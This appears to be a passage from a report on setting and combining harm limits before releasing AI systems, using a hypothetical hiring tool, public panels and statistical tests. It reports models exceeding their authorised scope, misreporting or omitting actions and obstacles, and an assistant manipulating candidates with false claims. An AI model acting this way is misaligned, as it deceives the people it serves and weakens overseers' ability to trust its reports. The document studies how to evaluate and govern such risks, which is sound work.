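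Suppose a panel compares imaginary hiring tools that each forward 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 applicants. One tool treats men and women equally and finds 1,500 suitable people. The other finds 1,600 but leaves some women out:

| Choice | Women's shortfall with the more accurate tool | Panel prefers | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | The equal tool | 80 is too many |
| 2 | 40 | The more accurate tool | 40 is acceptable |
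| 3 | 60 | The equal tool | The limit is between 40 and 60 |

The panel's limit corresponds to an impact ratio between 0.88 and 0.92, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule's 0.8. Three more choices would narrow the range from 20 places to 2.5.

The answers also imply that the panel would give up at most 1.7 to 2.5 suitable candidates to restore one woman's place. The vendor can apply this limit to the models from its search for less discriminatory alternatives. Moving from Model A to Model B loses 20 suitable people and restores 36 places, or about 0.6 people per place, so the panel should favour it. Moving on to Model C loses 5 suitable people per place, which is over the limit. The panel's choices therefore point to Model B.

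However, the limit of 40 to 60 applies only when the tool finds 100 additional suitable people. If it found 20, the same rate would justify a shortfall of only 8 to 12. To find out whether the panel also has a fixed cut-off, the vendor could ask whether its members would accept a shortfall of 60 if the tool found 300 additional suitable people. Anyone who still refuses probably thinks that no benefit makes up for that much discrimination.

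Health economists compare different kinds of harm using the person trade-off, a method the Norwegian economist Erik Nord did much to develop. People say how many patients with one condition a service would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with another. The vendor could describe one change that stops recruiters from seeing health inferences about 100 applicants, and another that restores places to qualified women. If a panel member considers the changes equally worthwhile when the second restores 20 places, she is treating one lost place as equal to five exposures. That ratio is an exchange rate between discrimination and privacy, which the earlier methods lacked.

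The vendor can check such answers for consistency. If a lost place equals five exposures and an exposure equals four misleading summaries, a lost place should equal 20 misleading summaries. In health studies, people's answers often fail this test. Some people also refuse to trade. A version of the method used in the 1990s to measure the global burden of disease asked experts to compare extending the lives of healthy people with extending those of disabled people, and critics objected to the question itself. The vendor should report refusals, since leaving them out would make the public look more willing to trade than it is.

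Surveys that ask people to choose between options can produce a number where discussion did not. A survey by OHE, a British health economics research organisation, found that the public starts to give priority to severe conditions at a loss of about 65 per cent of remaining healthy life, well below NICE's cut-off of 85 per cent. But the pharmaceutical industry's trade association paid for the survey, *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, and a lower cut-off would let its members charge more for more drugs.

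It seems best to hold the discussion first and then ask each participant to make the choices alone. NICE may be moving towards something similar. In its recommendations after the 2025 workshops, it suggested testing the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 in a survey of this kind.

### Rating discrimination beside deaths and dollars

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate very different AI risks on one severity scale. Theirs was a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause each level of harm within five years. The scale had ten columns, including these:

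| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

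The retailer's shortfall of 120 women could count as "clear" discrimination, which is rated minor, or as "noticeable bias", which is rated lower, as negligible. If fifty retailers used the tool, the discrimination might count as "widespread" and rank with dozens of deaths. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. Even the two columns with numbers are inconsistent, since one death corresponds to about $1 million at the top of the substantial level but $10,000 at the top of the severe level.

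One expert measured discrimination in lives and money, predicting that practical safeguards could not keep deaths from discriminatory AI below 100 in five years and would struggle to keep losses under $20 billion a year. Both figures fall on boundaries of the scale, so the scale may have shaped the estimate. "Substantial" ends at 100 deaths, and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, which is $20 billion a year for five years. A woman who loses a job because of her sex and finds a similar one elsewhere would add almost nothing to either total, although she has suffered discrimination.

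Saeri and colleagues report that the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards. For discrimination, "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a huge financial loss or worldwide oppression, and a regulator could not base a threshold on the figure without knowing which. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10 per cent mark they use for comparison.

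The experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Relying too much on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. The severity scale may miss part of what people care about, though the two rankings came from different groups, since only experts in each risk rated its severity. A vendor could reasonably ask experts how many people a tool will harm and let a panel decide how much that matters.

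### Who asks the question, and who uses the answer

Organisers can influence a panel without meaning to. In the 2019 medical scenarios, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity worker. In the recruitment scenario, the witnesses were staff from recruitment agencies, who would use such a system, rather than people it might reject. The choice of witnesses may explain some of the difference between the votes. Kennedy, writing about experts' influence on such panels, reports that the ICO itself thought the emphasis on AI's accuracy might have made jurors too trusting.

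The order of the questions may also affect where people draw the line. The 2025 advertising juries started with very little data and added more, so a postcode may have looked intrusive partly because it came late. A vendor could run a second panel that starts with the most intrusive tool and removes features. If one panel stops at "measures gaps" and the other at "guesses the reason", the vendor should report both answers and adopt the stricter one until it has better evidence.

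Another weakness is the small number of jurors. Even if the 36 jurors of 2019 had been a random sample, their 20 votes for the middle system in recruitment would be compatible with support from about 40 to 71 per cent of the public. In Manchester the three systems got six votes each, while 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty, so discussion within each jury may have made its members' views more alike. A panel is therefore better for finding out which reasons people still accept after discussing them than for measuring how many people hold a view.

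The choice of question can do more damage than any of this. The 2019 juries assumed that explanations reduce accuracy, but van der Veer and colleagues concede that simple models sometimes perform just as well. A vendor could similarly ask how many women's places the public would give up for a better tool, even though Model A restores 48 places without losing any suitable candidates. The vendor should search for such alternatives first, and the panel should be free to call its own witnesses and reject the question.

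Organisations can also ignore the public's answer. NICE ultimately applies the values its Board endorses, according to *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health*. The 2025 workshops did not cover NICE's main spending limit in any depth, and that December the government announced that the limit would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

The evidence that the advertising juries changed the ICO's position is weak. Mondaq's *ICO recommends exceptions to cookie consent requirements* reports that in May 2026 the ICO advised the government that behavioural advertising should still require consent. This agreed with the juries, but the ICO already wanted to steer websites away from such tracking before they met. The vendor could promise in advance either to adopt the panel's limit or to publish its reasons for choosing a looser one.

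### When a majority sets the limit for a minority

A panel that mirrors the population contains mostly people who will not suffer the harm. If 5 per cent of the public have the kind of foreign work history that the tool flags as doubtful, a randomly selected panel of 18 has a 40 per cent chance of including none of them. Even when they are included, the others can outvote them. In the 2025 NICE workshops, most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups. A few, mostly younger people from ethnic minorities, strongly supported it and thought the others did not understand how inequality affects health.

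The majority may have had good reasons, such as a belief in treating every patient alike. But people who bear no risk have less reason to examine it closely. The NICE Citizens Council made a related point in 2008 when it suggested taking more account of people with first-hand experience of an illness.

There are several ways to give affected people more influence. Suppose a panel of 20 includes four women with career breaks. Each of the four would accept a shortfall of at most 10, while each of the other 16 would accept 60:

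| Decision rule | Largest shortfall that passes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 |
| Average of all 20 answers | 50 |
| Average with half the weight for each group | 35 |
| Veto for the affected group | 10 |

The choice of rule changes the limit by a factor of six even though nobody's opinion has changed, so the vendor has to set the rule before anyone votes.

Anthropic's exercise used software that grouped participants by how they voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which favoured statements with support in every group. With two groups, a statement with 90 per cent support in one and 10 per cent in the other scores 0.09, while one with 60 per cent in both scores 0.36. This makes it harder for a large group to impose its view. But because the groups are based on votes, women with career breaks might be spread across both, and the scoring would then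 not protect them.

A veto gives affected people the strongest protection, but it has drawbacks. Someone must decide who counts as affected, and affected people disagree among themselves. Some may have grown so used to discrimination that they accept too much of it. A veto can also leave affected people worse off. If the best tool on the market has a shortfall of 48 and the four women block it, the retailer goes back to recruiters who leave out 192. The women should be told this before they vote.

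A limited veto seems fairest. The whole panel would propose a limit, and the affected group could tighten it but not loosen it. A tool that exceeded the tighter limit could go on sale only for a fixed period, and only if it did less harm to that group than the process it replaced. Neither the panel nor the affected group could approve illegal discrimination.

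## Turning separate limits into one release decision

Tests, prohibitions and a public panel can give the vendor a separate limit for each kind of harm, but the vendor has to make one decision about the whole tool. Because the limits have no common unit, the vendor needs a rule for combining them, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions.

### Four ways to combine limits

Suppose assessors grade the harms of two hiring systems from 1 (slight) to 4 (worst). System A gets 1 for discrimination, 1 for privacy and 4 for manipulation. System B gets 2, 3 and 2.

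| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Every limit must pass: no grade of 4 | A fails, B passes |
| Every limit must pass: no grade above 2 | Both fail |
| Strict priority, discrimination first | A is better |
| Strict priority, manipulation first | B is better |
| Sum of the grades | A is better, 6 to 7 |
| Outranking, with a veto at two grades | Neither outranks the other |

Requiring a system to meet every limit avoids setting an exchange rate between harms, because good results on one harm cannot make up for bad results on another. A vendor whose system fails also knows which harm to work on. However, the rule cannot rank two systems that both pass, and it rejects a system that narrowly misses one limit just as it rejects one that fails them all.

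Under a strict order of priority, the vendor compares systems on the most important harm and considers the next one only to break a tie. This suits people who think that no gain in privacy can justify more discrimination. But exact ties are rare, so a system with a shortfall of 40 women would beat one with 41, even if the second were far better on everything else.

The vendor could treat differences of up to 10 places as ties and decide them on privacy, but its preferences may then form a cycle. Suppose three systems have shortfalls of 36, 44 and 52, and the ones with larger shortfalls protect privacy better. The vendor would prefer the second to the first and the third to the second on privacy, but the first to the third on discrimination, because their shortfalls differ by 16 places.

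A weighted score uses every grade, and critics can see and challenge the weights. But giving the grades different numbers can change the winner, as it can in a risk matrix. If the grades were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, A would score 10 and B 8, so B would win. B also wins with the original numbers if manipulation counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other harms.

The French researcher Bernard Roy began developing outranking methods in the 1960s. One system outranks another if it is at least as good on enough of the criteria and not much worse on any. Suppose the three harms have equal weight, "enough" means 60 per cent of the total weight, and a system cannot outrank another if it is two grades worse on any harm. A is at least as good as B on two of the three harms, but it is two grades worse on manipulation, so it does not outrank B. B does not outrank A either,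 because it is at least as good on only one harm, which is less than 60 per cent of the weight.

To decide on release, the vendor can compare each system with an imaginary one that is only just acceptable, say with a grade of 2 for every harm. B is at least as good on discrimination and manipulation and only one grade worse on privacy, so it passes. A fails because of the veto. Outranking can therefore allow a small excess on one harm but not a large one. But somebody must choose the weights, the 60 per cent figure and the size of the veto, and few applicants could follow the calculation.

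When harms lack a common unit, the best approach seems to be to set a short list of limits that every system must meet, then use an outranking comparison or a written argument to choose among the systems that pass. Harms of a single kind that have a unit, such as women's places at several retailers, can safely be added together.

The list should be short because each extra limit that can block a release makes release less likely. If a good system has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 12 independent limits, it has a 28 per cent chance of meeting them all. Limits can also conflict, for example when the vendor needs sensitive data to find the cause of a disparity. If no system passes, the retailer has to rely on its recruiters instead.

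A vendor should reserve vetoes for harms that would each justify stopping a release on their own. Before testing, it should check that at least one known system or process could plausibly meet every limit. If none could, either the limits are too strict or nobody should automate the task. The vendor can judge which is true more honestly before it knows its own scores.

A system can also meet every limit and still be unacceptable as a whole, which may be why CEN-CENELEC's draft standard has separate criteria for overall residual risk. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants suffer each of three harms. The harms could fall on 6 per cent of applicants, with one harm each, or on the same 2 per cent, with all three. Both cases give the same results against the separate limits, so the vendor should count how many people suffer more than one harm.

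### When a measured result counts as a pass

If a tool fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 300 trials without a failure can rule out only rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For other tests without failures, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of the upper bound at the same confidence level. The trials must be independent, which excludes a test made up of 300 variations on ten CVs.

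The same caution applies to published zeros. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. The improvement is too large to be luck in any reasonable sample. But if the zero came from 100 attempts, the true rate could still be 3 per cent.

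A small test can also reject a good tool. If the limit is 1 per cent and the tool's true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. With 3,000 trials, the vendor can allow up to 20 failures and still show that the rate is below 1 per cent, so the same tool passes about 92 per cent of the time.

Running many checks at once makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent checks each have a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The vendor can cut the chance for each check to 0.25 per cent, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less but makes real faults easier to miss. Retesting each flagged difference on fresh data is usually better.

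If the vendor must instead prove that its tool meets every limit, a tool that exceeds one of them can pass only if the test for that limit is wrong. If each test wrongly passes a tool at most 5 per cent of the time, the chance of wrongly releasing the tool is also at most 5 per cent, however many limits there are. But adding limits makes a good tool more likely to be rejected. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it passes them all only 12 per cent of the time. Larger samples raise that chance without loosening any limit.

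Repeating a test until the tool passes is much more dangerous. A bad tool with a 5 per cent chance of passing each time has a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The vendor should bear the burden of proof, as with disparity thresholds, so the whole plausible range must be within the limit. If Model B leaves out 36 women in a test on 10,000 applications, the margin of error is about 32 places, so the true shortfall could be about 68 and the model fails a limit of 60. If a test on 50,000 applications gives the same result per 10,000, the margin is about 14 and the model passes.

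Requiring proof from the vendor favours the status quo, because nobody asks recruiters to prove anything. This matters when the existing process is clearly worse. In that case, a time-limited release is better than a lower standard of proof, because the vendor still has to produce the evidence later.

The vendor should write a test plan that records the harmful event, the measure, the limit, the number of trials and the number of retests it will allow. CEN-CENELEC's draft treats this plan as a written document in the risk management file. The vendor should date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the product team before testing begins.

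### A worked decision

Suppose the vendor rebuilds its hiring tool around Model B and adds a chat assistant. It wants to sell the tool to five retailers that together receive 50,000 applications a year. The vendor's head of compliance, who does not report to the sales department, signs the test plan.

The plan starts with the vendor's four absolute limits, which rule out health inferences, the use of sex or pregnancy in scoring, invented deadlines, and lower scores for jobs missing from a company register. An auditor checks the code, the database, and the assistant's messages and finds no breach.

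To set its discrimination limit, the vendor consults a panel of 24 people, including six women who have taken career breaks. The panel decides that nobody should sell a tool with a shortfall above 60 women per 10,000 applications, whatever its benefits. The six women use their limited veto to tighten the limit to 50. A tool with a shortfall above 50 but no higher than 60 may therefore be sold for up to a year, and only if it leaves out fewer women than the retailers' recruiters do.

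The privacy limit is 0.1 per cent of summaries, so a recruiter could guess an undisclosed illness or pregnancy for at most 10 applicants a year at a typical retailer. The panel also sets the limits for manipulation and misleading summaries.

| What the vendor measures | Limit | Result | Highest plausible value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shortfall per 10,000 applications | 60, tightened to 50 | 41, from 50,000 applications | 55 | Meets 60 but not 50 |
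| Summaries from which a reader can guess an undisclosed illness or pregnancy | 0.1% | 1 of 6,000 | 0.08% | Pass |
| Assistant's conversations that contain a manipulative tactic, first test | 1% | 9 of 600 | Above the limit | Fail |
| The same, after a correction | 1% | 1 of 600 | 0.9% | Pass |
| Fall in recruiters' recognition of relevant experience when they read summaries | 5 points | 2 points, from 2,000 judgements with summaries and 2,000 without | 3.6 points | Pass |

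In the first manipulation test, the assistant falsely told nine candidates that other people were waiting for the job. The vendor rewrote the assistant's instructions and tested it on 600 new conversations. The plan allowed one retest and required 97.5 per cent confidence on each attempt, instead of 95, so that the chance of passing a bad assistant across both attempts was at most 5 per cent.

The vendor might record its reasons as follows:

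> We will sell the tool to five retailers for twelve months. It breaches none of the absolute limits. Its shortfall is probably about 41 women per 10,000 applications but could be 55. The higher figure meets the panel's limit of 60 but not the limit of 50 that the women with career breaks chose. We are using the temporary exception because, on the same applications, recruiters left out about 190 women. The best rival left out about 50, so we know of no product that is clearly better. We rejected Model C, which has no shortfall, because it would lose another 180 suitable candidates, which the panel considered too many. We did not use the good privacy result to justify the shortfall. The assistant failed its first manipulation test, but we corrected the cause and it passed the only retest we had allowed. We do not know whether the tool treats women over 60 fairly. It forwarded 34 of 200, or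 17 per cent, but the true rate could be from 12 to 22 per cent. A recruiter will read every application from this group that the tool rejects. The head of compliance owns this decision and can withdraw the tool without asking the sales department. Permission to sell ends after twelve months unless we can show that the shortfall is below 50.

Another company could reasonably decide differently. It would block the tool if it gave the six women an unconditional veto, and it might release the tool with no end date if it added up the scores, because the tool comfortably passed three of the four measured limits.

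The vendor could also meet the stricter limit partly by collecting more data. If the true shortfall is 41, a test on about 127,000 applications would bring the highest plausible value below 50. A year of sales would bring the total to only 100,000 applications and the highest plausible value to 51, so the vendor would still have to improve the tool slightly.

### Signs of a badly set limit

A limit very close to the system's score is suspicious. If the old tool had a shortfall of 120 and the vendor's limit was 125, a reviewer should ask for a reason that does not depend on the score, such as a panel's answer or a competitor's result. The match may be a coincidence, and a vendor can show this with a test plan dated before the score was known.

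A disappointing score does not justify changing a limit after the test, though new evidence about the harm can, for example if a court rules that a practice is more serious than anyone thought. The vendor can guard against changing limits to suit a score by applying any looser limit only to later products and publishing the old limit beside the new one.

It is not always clear why a company has changed a limit. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that "downgrading deception" looked like a mistake. OpenAI gave general criteria for the change, but there is no evidence that a test result prompted it. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the same revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable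 safeguards. Announcing this policy in advance is more honest than changing the requirements quietly, but the policy lets a less careful company influence OpenAI's limit.

Averages can hide a group that bears most of the harm. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants have worked abroad, and a tool wrongly flags 10.5 per cent of their CVs as doubtful, compared with 0.5 per cent of other applicants' CVs. The overall rate is 1 per cent, so the tool would meet a 1 per cent limit even though it is 21 times as likely to wrongly flag applicants who have worked abroad.

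A limit needs an owner who can stop the release and must explain the decision afterwards. If a committee approves the limit, the product team runs the test and the sales department sets the launch date, each can say that another accepted the risk.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. These reasons did not involve a count of deaths or injuries.

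Poor reporting is an epistemic harm because it leaves users with false beliefs about what a system did. It also makes other harms harder to find, since people often depend on a model's own account to notice that it exceeded its instructions. This is a good reason to let a reporting failure block a release on its own instead of adding it to a total score.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the pass mark, the date it set that mark or the model's scores, but other documents give some idea of the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (early September 2026) lists tests of whether the predecessor obeyed restrictions and avoided deceiving users. OpenAI's safety overview for that model describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a failed test can stop even the company's own staff from using a model. OpenAI had also strengthened its alignment thresholds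 after an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI may have used the predecessor's performance as the bar. That would have been very strict, because the predecessor's published score for exceeding the authorised target was 0 per cent, and a single unauthorised action would put the new model above it. OpenAI might instead have allowed a small margin. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company needed to balance the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a trade-off than a fixed limit.

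Later releases suggest that OpenAI does not always block a model for scoring worse than its predecessor. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them it more often failed to mention obstacles that had kept it from doing its work. The company may have judged these omissions less serious than the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without knowing how OpenAI combines its test results.

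In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson agrees with the outcome but argues that governments, rather than a private company, should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He notes that OpenAI had to scrap the model a day before its developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. These consequences are evidence that OpenAI was applying a real standard, because a company is unlikely to invent one that drives customers away. They are also a reason to worry about the next decision, since a company with less money or a stronger rival might not accept them.

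On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, meaning comprehensive arguments from evidence about risk. Such documents would put the burden of proof on the developer, and they would help outsiders more if they included the pass marks. A developer worried that this would encourage people to train models for the test can publish the pass marks and keep the test questions secret.

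### Monitoring and reopening the decision

Monitoring can begin before the public uses a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring while only company staff have access. The hiring tool's vendor could let one retailer run the tool alongside its recruiters for a month, without acting on the tool's results.

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, providers are expected to collect, review and act on information after release. The draft's definition of post-market monitoring, adapted from the AI Act, includes identifying any need for immediate correction. Providers therefore need a limit for the monitoring data too, and they cannot reuse the one from the release test.

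The five retailers receive about 4,200 applications a month. If the true shortfall stays at 41 per 10,000, chance alone will push the monthly figure above 60 about three times a year. Staff who see that many false alarms will soon ignore them. The vendor could instead catch sudden faults by investigating any month above 130, which would almost never happen by chance. It could also compare the total for the last twelve months with the panel's limit, which would catch a slow decline.

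Complaints rarely reveal manipulation, so the vendor should repeat the manipulation test on a sample of real conversations. It should also rerun the original tests after every update and compare the results with those of the version it first approved.

The decision record should list the events that reopen the decision:

- The tool breaches an absolute limit.
- The yearly total exceeds a measured limit.
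- The vendor retrains the model, or a retailer uses it for another kind of job or forwards a much smaller share of applicants.
- A rival product or a new method shows that a much smaller harm is possible.
- A court, a regulator or the people affected show that a harm is more serious than the vendor assumed.
- The permission to sell expires.

The vendor can sometimes keep selling after it reopens the decision. If a rival cuts its shortfall to 20, the vendor might continue sales for three months while it tries the same method, because going back to recruiters would leave out more women in the meantime. But if a log turns out to contain health inferences, every day of delay exposes more applicants, so the head of compliance should be able to switch the feature off the same day.
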